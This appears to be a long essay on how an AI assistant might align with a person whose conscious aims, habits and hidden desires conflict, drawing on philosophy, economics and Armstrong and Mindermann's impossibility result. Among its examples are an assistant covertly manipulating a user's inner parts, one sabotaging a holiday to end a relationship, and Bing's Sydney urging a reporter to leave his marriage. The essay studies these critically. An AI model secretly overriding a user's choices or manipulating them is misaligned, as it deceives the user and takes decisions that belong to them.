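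Replying to Dai, Hanson described how the two parts might make peace. The conscious part would hold values closer to the aims of the unconscious part, which would then need to rewrite them less often. The number theorist, for instance, might care from the start about mathematics that other people admire and use. He would gain status sooner and avoid a bewildering change of values in middle age. But Hanson also noted that people win friends and allies by sincerely professing better motives than the ones they act on. A person with less inner conflict would have to be more honest with others and could lose that advantage.

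One reason to expect both sides to gain is Hanson's general claim that every side in a conflict can expect more from a deal than from all-out war. Caplan disputed this on Econlib (2009), arguing that some people are better at fighting than at anything else, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. A reader then noted that Hanson would be right if fighting uses up resources and neither side overestimates its chances. Under those conditions, some deal gives each side what it could expect from fighting plus a share of the resources saved.

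The novelist has about fourteen free hours a week. Suppose she spends four of them arguing with herself, two writing and eight watching videos. If she settled on four hours of writing and ten of videos, both aims would gain two hours. In general, if the sides expect *a* and *b* from a fight that costs *c*, they both do better with any split of the form

*a* + *x* and *b* + (*c* − *x*), where 0 < *x* < *c*

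This works only for things that people can divide. A wish to publish a novel and a wish never to be judged have no obvious middle point. Each side must also keep the deal and know what the other wants. Another of Caplan's readers described a business dispute that went to court because each company thought the other was after its most valuable assets, though their goals hardly conflicted.

A commenter on Alexander's post made a similar argument about bad habits. He said that people fight a habit without asking what it gets them, and that when they do ask, they find something they want, or once wanted, and could get in a better way. If the novelist scrolls because it gives her two hours when nobody needs her, a walk might do as well. The commenter offered no data and was far too confident that this always works, but his argument suggests that an assistant could sometimes serve both aims.

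Dai then asked Hanson whether the conscious part would owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely by building a powerful AI with its current values, before the unconscious part could change them. Hanson answered that human minds are not built for either part to function without the other, and that he had no reliable opinions about a complete redesign. But the practical argument for compromise depends on the two parts being stuck with each other. If an AI could free one from the other, Hanson would need a moral argument for compromise, which he didn't give.

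### Does the unconscious have preferences?

Compromise also requires a second party, and Yudkowsky doubted that there was one. He argued that the only "master" with a single coherent purpose is natural selection, and that the influences it has left in people's minds are scattered and do not plan. In his view, these influences matter because they are part of the conscious person, and he felt no obligation to treat them as a separate party. Dai answered that by "master" he had meant the unconscious parts of a living mind, not evolution.

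Distal motives, the genetic or cultural pressures that shaped a behaviour, are easy to confuse with the plan in a person's head. Hanson distinguishes the two in *Hidden Motives*, a Minds Almost Meeting podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, and explains that his book with Simler is about distal motives. If the number theorist's interest in status is only distal, he has no unconscious desire for status that an AI could weigh against his conscious aims.

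Alexander argued along these lines in 2011. He wrote that people should negotiate only with intelligent beings, and that it would make no sense to offer a tornado some empty villages to destroy if it agreed to spare the towns. In his account, the unconscious has tendencies rather than preferences. It seeks reward and avoids punishment, and it will not keep its side of a bargain. Alexander did not want people to repress every urge, because urges suppressed too hard may come back stronger. He compared giving in a little to setting controlled burns, which people do to prevent larger wildfires and not because they owe the fire anything.

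He imagined some buttons to tell a tendency from a preference. He is on a diet and feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If there were instead only a red button that would teleport a cookie from the store into his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. If a green button removed the urge to eat cookies, he would press it without hesitation. If someone took the cookie away and distracted him, he would not be upset later about missing it.

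Timmy, a boy who wants to be an astronaut, would respond differently. He would press a button that made him an astronaut and refuse to press one that took away the wish. He would be angry if someone distracted him and he missed the application deadline for astronaut school. Timmy wants a result and will take any route to it, whereas the urge to eat a cookie depends on having a cookie in view. Psychologists look for this kind of flexibility to try to distinguish goals from habits.

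Commenters soon found cases that did not fit. One wrote that someone who craves heroin comes up with creative new ways of getting it rather than just repeating what worked before, and this looks like a preference. Another replied that the same person might gladly press a button that removed the craving and consider the problem solved, while someone who wanted peace on earth would never agree to stop wanting it. The craving resembles Timmy's wish in the red-button case and the cookie in the green-button case.

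The red button seems to test whether a desire can guide new plans, and so whether it is a goal at all. The green button seems to test whether the person endorses the desire, because the conscious person decides whether to press the button. Heroin can therefore be a goal that the person disowns.

The green button may not even measure endorsement reliably. One commenter hated procrastinating but avoided trying techniques against it "out of fear they might actually work". Something seems to have protected the unwanted habit, much as Timmy would protect his dream. Another commenter noted that a person can endorse a desire at one time and not at another. Reading a website for fun is an unwelcome temptation the night before a job interview but a good way to relax the night after. The novelist might feel the same about videos before and after finishing a chapter. Alexander conceded in the discussion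 that his model was too simple.

Dai's number theorist passes the red-button test because Dai gives him an unconscious part that abandons mathematics for politics once politics offers a better route to status. So Dai and Alexander disagree partly about whether real people have unconscious aims that adapt in this way. Experiments have produced little good evidence that they do, which favours Alexander for now. This lack of evidence does not rule out cases like that of the heroin user, who is well aware of the craving.

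### When an intuition corrects a principle

Even if the unconscious has no preferences of its own, people often trust its judgments over their conscious principles. One commenter gave an example from ethics. People build a moral theory to fit their intuitions, and then a philosopher shows that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Many people recoil from this and revise the theory, even if they can't say what is wrong with the argument. They treat their reaction as better evidence of their values than the theory.

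Some people who trusted their principles over their intuitions did great harm. *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* lists cases in which people's theories led them to act worse than their habits and wordless intuitions would have. The list includes most early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wrote a treatise on the human effects of technology and murdered innocent people. It also includes milder cases, such as friends so strict about literal honesty that they refused to click on the user agreements for video games. These cases provide some of the evidence Hanson's comparison needs, but they are not a systematic sample.

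Intuitions can also need correcting. Alexander intuitively valued the life of a photogenic American above that of a starving Ethiopian, and he rejected that intuition. Both it and the reaction against the Repugnant Conclusion arrive without reasons, and they may feel equally strong. An AI that served only explicit principles would discard both, while giving every intuition its full weight would mean keeping both. To keep one and discard the other, an AI needs a normative assumption about which reactions are mistakes.

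People can reasonably want the conscious side to have the last word even if they don't believe it is wiser, because only the conscious side can directly tell an assistant what it thinks of a reaction and correct the assistant's misunderstandings. A person's intuitions would still count as evidence that she weighs when she answers.

### Aligning an AI with a person whose parts disagree

The division into one conscious and one unconscious mind is doubtful. In *Hypocrisy*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that the brain consists of specialised systems, and that it is a mistake to look for a single self behind a person's words and deeds. If he is right, an AI might have to deal with many parts rather than two.

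Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) call the general difficulty *the self-unalignment problem*. In their simple model, a person consists of parts with different goals, a picture of the world that the parts share, and a procedure, Σ, that turns what the parts want into actions, much as an election turns votes into a government. "What the person wants" could then mean the output of Σ, the wishes of the separate parts, or the output of some better procedure. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether such a person would count as aligned with themselves. Under most definitions of alignment, the answer is no or unclear.

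An AI could align with the output of Σ, which includes what the person asks for. Suppose someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant reasons that the user would probably work more if they stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art. Making them stop would follow the request, though the assistant may understand that the user doesn't really want this. Kulveit and Hadshar also warn that a capable system could learn how the parts interact and change them to win more approval. The AI would then treat the user as the unconscious part treats the number theorist.

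An AI could instead align with the parts of a person, by learning what each one wants and working out a better settlement between them than the person has managed. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks for help choosing a nice place for a holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user stays in the relationship only because they fear living alone, that they could overcome this fear, and that they secretly know they would prefer someone less selfish. So it books somewhere horrible to start the fight that will end the relationship.

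The AI might be right about the fear. But the user has presumably been weighing that fear against affection, habit and much else for years, and so far has stayed. The AI has replaced the user's way of deciding with its own without telling them.

A third approach is to train a large model on everything and let it learn the parts, the procedure and the picture of the world together. Kulveit and Hadshar think something like this happens by default with language models. It is unclear what should happen once the AI can think much further than the person can. Values that are easier to represent or compute might grow at the expense of the rest, and the result could depend more on the training process than on what the person originally wanted.

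Kulveit and Hadshar consider several proposed solutions and find none sufficient. An AI could ask what people want to want, but those wishes conflict too, and there may be many stable ways to reconcile them. It could set up a market in which the parts of a person trade, perhaps using computation as the currency, but that would favour values that take little computation. They think that extrapolating what people would want if they knew more and thought more addresses the right problem, but is far from anything an engineer could build.

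The most precise proposal comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who studied a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one player without being worse for another, judged by each player's own beliefs. Critch proved that such a policy must, over time, give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes.

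Suppose one part of the novelist wants to write and each evening puts the chance that she will at 80%, while another part wants to watch videos and puts the chance that she will scroll at 80%. The two parts start with equal weight in the assistant's decisions. Each evening that she scrolls, each part's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to scrolling, which is 0.2 for the part that wants to write and 0.8 for the other. After one such evening the ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of videos, and after five it is 1,024 to 1. The assistant would then give the book almost no weight because the part of her that cares about it is too optimistic, a result Kulveit and Hadshar call "somewhat cruel".

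In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Most people considered the chatbot badly misaligned. Kulveit and Hadshar don't claim that it was well aligned, but they point out that the reporter presumably wanted both to stay with his wife and to get a shocking story, and that he got the story. They argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some way of handling a person's conflicting aims, so developers who haven't chosen one can't know how their system will behave.

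One commenter proposed that an AI should give up on inferring values and instead do what people tell it and avoid damage, since death and injury are easier to define than a good life. Kulveit replied that following instructions is a way of aligning with the output of Σ, and that an AI needs a fairly complex model of the speaker to understand them. Almost any action carries some risk of damage, so a strict ban could mean doing nothing. He added that even an AI meant only to follow instructions will discover what led people to give them, if it is a strong learner. That is probably true, but the AI would not have to act on what it discovers. For example, an assistant could suspect that its user is unhappy with their partner and still book a good hotel.

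## Does a goal count if the person would endorse it on reflection?

When an assistant infers a goal that a person has never mentioned, it could count the goal if she would accept it as her own after informed reflection, and disregard it if she would reject it. The novelist would probably endorse her wish for two hours in which nobody needs her, so the assistant would leave her evenings alone. It would still help her write despite her wish to avoid being judged, because she would probably reject that wish.

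This endorsement test is attractive because it seems to rely only on her values. But she has never considered either goal, so someone must decide how much she has to learn before her answer counts, and how much she may change while learning it.

### Second-order desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed an influential version of the idea in 1971. People have desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt gave special weight to second-order volitions, which occur when a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, but be determined never to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

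Frankfurt compared three kinds of addict, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict also has a desire to abstain, and he wants that desire to win. The willing addict is just as dependent but is happy about it. The third has no view either way. Frankfurt called him a wanton, someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*). An assistant that followed Frankfurt would help the unwilling addict quit.

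A record of choices would not distinguish these addicts. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five and so got two. A program that inferred their preferences from what they received would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

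Frankfurt's account works less well for goals that a person has never noticed. If the novelist does not know that she wishes for solitude, she cannot want that wish to move her or want it not to, so she has neither endorsed nor rejected the goal. *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the idea of a wanton to anyone who acts on desires that do not result from second-order volitions, which includes the novelist when she scrolls every night. The assistant would have to ask what she would want if she noticed her wish, which is a question about hypothetical desires rather than her actual ones.

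Another objection, raised by the philosopher Gary Watson in 1975, is that second-order desires are still desires, so it is unclear why they should override the others. A gay man who grew up in a church that condemns him may deeply want not to want men. An assistant that deferred to this second-order desire would help him suppress his sexuality.

### What a better-informed person would want

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as what he would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. If a patient with pneumonia asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works best, when medicine A does, his actual preference is for B but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks that ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences, which he had earlier called "true"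 preferences. Nobody can observe them directly, but they are still meant to be the person's own, not a doctor's or a government's.

Harsanyi does not count every urge or taste as a preference. He excludes a compulsive hand-washer's urge to wash, which Caplan would include, and the tastes of people who have talked themselves into liking what is fashionable. He would go by an addict's own careful judgment and treat a serious attempt to get medical help as a sign that the judgment was sincere.

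Unnoticed wants pose no special problem for Harsanyi, because he thinks people acquire many of their wants through largely unconscious learning, by repeating whatever has satisfied them before. This mostly serves them well, but it can lead them astray. Someone may dislike a new acquaintance because his accent recalls a bad teacher, and never find out why. Presumably the dislike would fade if he learned its cause. By contrast, a man who has drunk coffee every morning for years may never have compared it with the alternatives, but it matters little whether he has chosen the best drink.

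Harsanyi also separates desires from preferences. Jack, a heavy smoker, may feel the desire to smoke more strongly than the desire to quit, and he usually acts on it, but he would prefer to quit. So even if an assistant showed that an unnoticed desire was driving someone's behaviour, it would not know how the person would rank that desire against others. The novelist might learn that she scrolls to avoid being judged, and decide that her peace of mind is worth more than a book.

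Even if a preference is fully informed and truly the person's own, others may have no reason to help satisfy it. In his work on utilitarianism, Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the good that society should promote, however well informed the person is.

The philosopher Richard Brandt was more specific about how the information should reach the person. In 1979 he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which someone repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this process. The person does not have to approve of the desire, so the test applies easily to one she has never noticed. But it can give odd results. If the novelist's fear of judgment came from a teacher's contempt when she was seven, it might be too ingrained to fade, and it would then count as rational even if she hated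 it.

In 1986 Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, drinking them is in Lonnie's interest even if he has no desire for them, not even an unnoticed one.

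Railton added that people can learn what is good for them without understanding why. If Lonnie happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may start to want more of it. A habit that someone can't explain may therefore be evidence of what is good for them. If the novelist were rested and cheerful after her evenings on the phone, an assistant would have some reason not to interfere.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

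*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a test of this kind for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humanity. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, even though his decision is for A. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they agreed strongly enough.

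Yudkowsky suggested some rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't.

Yudkowsky also considers goals that people hide from themselves. Suppose Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve, but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that murdering Steve would not help Fred. In another version, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky excludes this killing from Fred's volition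 too, although Fred now openly intends it.

The parts of a person he hasn't noticed can also be better than the parts he knows. Yudkowsky thought he might have some good in him that he had never noticed but would recognise if he saw it, and he intended the extrapolation to find it.

Yudkowsky wanted people to be much more cautious with one another than such an AI would need to be. In his view, a helpful friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. This rule for friends suits the novelist's assistant better than Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligence, because the assistant has four pages and a screen-time log to go on and cannot look inside her mind.

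### Huckleberry Finn

The endorsement test assumes that people judge better when they reflect. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the standard counterexample. Huck has run away from an abusive home and is travelling down the river with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like almost everyone he knows, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is wrong, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When he meets two slave hunters, he can't do it. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and keeps them away by making them think the man is his father, sick with smallpox.

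In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly suggests that Huck's gradual discovery of Jim's humanity stops him. If so, Huck does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, while sincerely believing that it is wrong. Elizabeth Harman's *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) gives Arpaly's general claim that people deserve praise for responding to whatever features in fact make an action right.

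Arpaly thinks that such cases are often ordinary. In one example, Ted says he is probably not a moral person, because he drinks, gambles and doesn't even mind that his brother is gay. But he does care whether people are miserable. When his friend Clarissa has a crisis, he buys her a drink so that she can relax and talk, although he believes that drinking is immoral. An assistant that held Ted to his stated morality would have talked him out of buying her the drink, which was a kind thing to do.

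Richard Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, disagrees with the view that Huck is unaware of his better motive. He thinks Huck already recognises his feeling for Jim as a moral one. Holton points out that Twain later described the episode as one in which "a sound heart & a deformed conscience come into collision". Twain had a similar experience when he was ten and saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. Twain believed the man had the right to do it, but it seemed to him "somehow wrong", for reasons he could not have explained.

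In *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?*, Robert Pippin makes the related objection that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for an unreflective response to the right reasons. If Holton or Pippin is right, Huck has two values and lacks the words for one of them. An assistant might then bring out the better one by asking him about Jim. Arpaly answers that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly, because someone could act as she describes even if Huck did not.

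On either reading, an assistant that followed only Huck's explicit principle would have helped him find the slave hunters. Frankfurt's test might give the same result, since Huck may well wish that his feelings for Jim didn't interfere with his duty. The informed-preference tests do better only if more information would change Huck's mind, which is far from certain. Arpaly argues that supporters of slavery were not, as a group, incompetent at forming moral beliefs, and some had thought about the subject for years. Reflection would help Huck only if he treated his sympathy as evidence instead of just trying to overcome it.

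We can't conclude that unavowed values are usually better, because Fred's hidden hatred is worse than his stated principles. Readers trust Huck's feelings because they already know that slavery is wrong, and an assistant would also need some moral knowledge of its own to tell Huck's case from Fred's.

Some philosophers hold that people's conduct reveals who they really are, including values they have never endorsed or noticed. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. This seems sensible in Huck's case. The best reason to help Jim escape is that Jim is entitled to his freedom, and that would be true even if Huck, deep down, wanted to turn him in.

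### Adaptive preferences

Huck learned his principles from his town. People also adjust what they want to what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox doesn't want the grapes because he cannot have them, yet if only his preferences matter, keeping him away from them does him no harm.

Elster distinguished adaptation from two similar processes, deliberate self-training and learning. Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want less, whereas people adapt without intending to. To see how learning differs from adaptation, suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned something about city life, he should still prefer it after moving back to the country. If he merely gets used to wherever he lives, moving back will reverse the preference.

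In a much graver case, Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme began to discuss it with them. If an assistant had asked them before then what they wanted, they might not have mentioned water. Nussbaum concludes that preferences alone cannot measure how well people are doing. She relies instead on a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health.

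A bad origin does not always make a preference bad. *The problem with suspiciously formed desires* (Pigliucci, 2013) reports a talk in which the philosopher Adam Elga argued that people should reconsider a preference only if they learn that it depends on a false claim, goes against what they really prefer, or conflicts with something that matters more to them. For example, someone may tire of his old friends just after he starts taking antidepressants. The timing is suspicious, but the drug may have helped him see the friendships more clearly. Pigliucci adds that every preference has an origin, and that he need not give up his taste for symphonies just because he heard them as a child.

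Elga's conditions are hard to apply to adaptive preferences, because someone who has adapted thoroughly may have no conflicting preference left. If a teacher long ago convinced the novelist that she had no talent, she might reflect for a month and still sincerely endorse the videos. She would be more likely to discover a wish to write if someone offered her a real chance to do it, such as a class where people liked her work. Elster thought experience of the alternatives should count, but he warned against too much of it. He wrote that people made to move between town and country every other year would be better informed but have less character.

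### Removing mistakes from choices

Economists have tried to find people's true preferences by removing the mistakes from their choices. The economist Richard Thaler tells of hiding a bowl of cashews at a dinner party after his guests ate half of it in five minutes and were about to spoil their appetites. Everyone was happy, but if people always choose what they prefer, he had made his guests worse off. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that governments and employers may steer people's choices in small ways, provided the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, Špecián (2019) points out that such steering requires a way to tell which preferences are true.

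In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that starts from choices alone. In their scheme, *x* is better for a person than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is also available, whatever the circumstances. The novelist chooses writing on Sunday and videos on Tuesday, so neither counts as better for her. But the analyst may discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, which isn't evidence that they want to be hit.

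Suppose the analyst discards the novelist's choice on Tuesday because the app started the next clip by itself. Only Sunday's choice remains, so the analyst concludes that the novelist prefers writing. But an analyst could equally discard Sunday's choice, because people often forget how tired they will be after work, and conclude that the novelist prefers the videos. The method works well when everyone agrees about what counts as a mistake. Otherwise, the result depends on which choices the analyst ignores.

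Beshears and colleagues proposed a list of warning signs that a choice is suspect, including accepting a default, facing a complicated decision, having little experience and being the target of marketing. Špecián asks how many choices would be left if economists applied the list strictly, and who would decide how much experience is enough. He also warns that the long-term preferences people report when they are calm may reflect what sounds respectable more than what they want. The novelist's wish to write a book could easily be one of these.

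In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that behavioural economists treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Correcting the shell's errors is supposed to reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. But psychologists have not found any such agent. Someone in a cafeteria may take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. He has made no logical error and isn't missing any facts. Perfect reasoning would not tell him which he likes more, because he may like whichever he sees first.

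The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that an economist can ask what someone would choose without certain errors and need not believe that the person has a rational agent inside. Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that they don't assume a complete set of hidden preferences, since their method leaves many options unranked. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that a consistent ranking remains once the errors are gone. The criticism is weak when the mistake is about facts, as with Ron's medicine or the American pedestrians. It is much stronger for the novelist, who knows exactly what she is giving up each evening.

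### Many endpoints and strange advisers

Even a person who makes no mistakes might reach different conclusions depending on how she reflects. The novelist might decide to write after spending a month reading about people who published their first book at sixty, but decide not to if she began with the memoirs of miserable novelists. Dai's number theorist would endorse mathematics one year and politics the next.

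Yudkowsky expected this problem. He thought different possible futures of the same Fred would probably design different AIs, so the AI should leave options open wherever it cannot predict the result and wait for people to decide. This limits the test but doesn't make it useless. If the novelist would resent a locked phone at the end of every plausible month of reflection, an assistant can rule out locking it without knowing whether she would choose to write.

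Reflection may also turn someone into a person she would not recognise. Špecián compares a wine connoisseur with someone who can barely tell red from white. The connoisseur has more information, but the wine also tastes different to her, so her opinion may be a poor guide to what a beginner would enjoy. Railton could answer that the connoisseur should say what the beginner ought to want, not what she wants for herself. But the philosopher David Sobel worried that a fully informed adviser might look down on the actual person's life, perhaps the way people imagine life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth living.

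Yet people may sometimes judge better after moving far from what they think now. Yudkowsky observes that Americans in 1800 would have found much about America in 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. His early rules for using the results therefore gave distant future selves more power to stop an action than to demand one. For example, if people's far more advanced descendants would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that might be a reason not to destroy all the cheesecake, but it is a poor reason to make people eat it. He partly withdrew these rules in the same essay because he worried they would make a bad starting design too hard to replace. They still seem sensible for an assistant, which has much less information to work from.

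### Is conscious reflection fit to judge?

Perry (2023), a psychology researcher and executive coach, makes a more basic objection in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*. She has spent ten years helping people examine their beliefs and decisions, and she thinks conscious reflection can take in only part of what people want and is not competent to govern the rest. She argues that what people call their values comes from experience, culture and sometimes trauma, and that someone who thinks she understands her values completely will surprise herself in a sufficiently new environment.

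Perry describes someone who keeps seeking out harsh, judgmental friends in an unconscious attempt to win their parents' love. If asked about their values, they would say they want to feel safe and loved, but they would keep choosing the same friends. People have probably told them many times to find better friends, without effect. Perry thinks AI should help people see more of their choices rather than try to work out their values and act on them.

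She offers no data, and her example partly counts against her view. The person in it eventually realises what they have been doing and becomes free to choose kinder friends, which looks like rejecting a goal on reflection. The realisation comes slowly, through experience, and a list of questions would not have produced it. This is a good reason to distrust a quick version of the endorsement test, but a weaker reason to abandon the test.

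Reflection may also favour goals that are easy to defend in words. In *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*, a therapist imagines Ash, who wants ice cream, and Bryce, who demands a reason and rejects every one Ash gives. The therapist argues that wants are feelings, not claims, so people do not have to justify them, although they may have good reasons not to act on them. If the assistant asked the novelist to defend her evenings, "I'm writing a book" would sound much better than "I like being left alone", but she should not lose the two hours because she argues for them badly.

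### Serving a role instead of a preference

Most of these tests are meant to identify the right preference to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers should not aim at preferences at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values can't be measured on a common scale. The novelist may never have settled how many evenings of peace a chapter is worth, but an AI that represented her with a single utility function would have to put a number on it. Preferences also change over time and differ between situations, so it is unclear which ones an AI should match. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently but gives no way to judge which are acceptable.

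Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that fit its role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task. A general assistant would follow standards for being a good assistant, which everyone with a stake had negotiated and agreed on. These standards could protect other people as well as the user, so an assistant would not have to work out whether Fred's wish to kill Steve was authentic before refusing to help.

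This fits how good human assistants behave. A secretary who suspected that her employer was afraid to finish a book might mention it once, at a good moment, and otherwise keep his mornings free. She would not try to work out what an ideal version of him would want, but she would still need some idea of what he would thank her for and what he would resent. His endorsement would therefore still matter, even if it was no longer the whole aim.

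Standards that people agree on can also be bad. In the Missouri of Twain's childhood, almost everyone would have said that a good assistant should help Huck return Jim to his owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that Jim had a stake and nobody had asked him. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on who takes part in the negotiation, and people who have adapted to having very little may not know what to ask for even if they take part.

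## Can behaviour alone show what a person wants?

Whatever standard an assistant follows, it needs some idea of what the person wants, and behaviour is usually its most plentiful evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, even under ideal conditions, an observer could not rule out any goal from behaviour alone.

Their observer knows how the person's surroundings work and the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It can already predict the person perfectly, so it would learn nothing by watching longer. It only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

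### Three accounts of a dieter

Suppose a man who says he is on a diet eats cake whenever it is in reach, but never goes out to buy any. At least three pairs fit him:

| | Eat cake in reach | Leave it | Go out for cake | Stay in | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational cake lover** | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | Picks the act with the higher reward |
| **Health seeker with weak will** | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | Picks the higher reward, but always eats food in reach |
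| **Contrary man** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Picks the act with the lower reward |

People who want different things can behave the same way. For example, three people each eat the cake in front of them and don't go to the shop for more. The first loves cake and values a slice at 0.3, but he values the trip to the shop at −0.4. The second wants to be healthy and would be better off without cake, but gives in on seeing it. The third reliably does the opposite of what he wants, which is to leave the cake on the table and go out for more.

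Nothing the dieter does is evidence against the contrary-man account. People reject it because of what they already know about other people.

Observing more behaviour would not establish what the dieter wants. Suppose he asks a friend to move the cake to another room. The request suggests that he wants to be healthy and is guarding against his own weakness, but a cake lover might also ask if he enjoyed seeming disciplined, and a man who acts against his own desires would ask because he wanted the cake to stay.

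For any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π, so p(R) = π. Every reward function therefore fits every behaviour under some planner, and the dieter could want cake, health or a stamp collection. Likewise, for any planner that can produce the behaviour, some reward function accounts for it.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which act is best, so an assistant can ignore it. A rational person's behaviour in one setting may also leave open what they would want in another, but an observer can resolve this by watching them in more settings. The dieter's case is worse because the policy already covers every setting, so further observation would not help.

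### The cost of a wrong guess

An assistant might hope to find a course of action that turns out tolerably well whatever the dieter wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that it can't. The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it obtains and the most that any policy could have obtained. If the assistant follows policy π, then

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

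Under some reward function, the assistant's regret is at least half the worst possible regret. The assistant can't rule that function out, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

The bound follows from comparing any R with its negative, −R. Let V be the total reward that the assistant's policy earns under R, and let B and W be the best and worst totals that any policy could earn. The regret under R is B − V. Under −R the signs flip, so the regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W whatever the assistant does, so at least one is at least (B − W)/2. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound.

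Suppose the assistant does the dieter's shopping, and buying cake is worth 1 if he is a cake lover and −1 if he is a health seeker. Buying none reverses these values. If the assistant buys cake for a health seeker, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever type he is, and no strategy can guarantee less.

This is a worst case. An assistant could do better on average if it had good reason to think that most such men are health seekers, but it would need evidence beyond the dieter's behaviour to think so.

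The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell when a system has manipulated someone. A system might show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the sales that they like the product. But a buyer would make the same purchase whether he is rational and wants the product after seeing the advertisement, or the advertisement disrupted his planner without changing his goals.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

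Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. An observer could do the same with planners and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy π but reveal nothing about what the person wants:

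- **(p_π, 0)**: The person wants nothing, since every act has a reward of 0. The planner p_π ignores the reward function and produces π.
- **(p_g, R_π)**: The person wants to do exactly what they do. R_π gives 1 to whatever act π prescribes and 0 to every other act, and the greedy planner p_g picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- **(−p_g, −R_π)**: The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The rewards are now −1 and 0, and the planner picks the lowest.

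For the dieter, the greedy pair gives 1 point for eating cake when it is within reach and 1 point for staying in when it isn't. The pair predicts his behaviour perfectly, but it gives an assistant no reason to change anything, because on its account he already gets everything he wants.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the dieter's whole policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit him also reproduce the policy when the planner is run on the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate pair consists of the program for the policy plus a few short instructions, so it is within a few hundred bits of the minimum. A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude these pairs.

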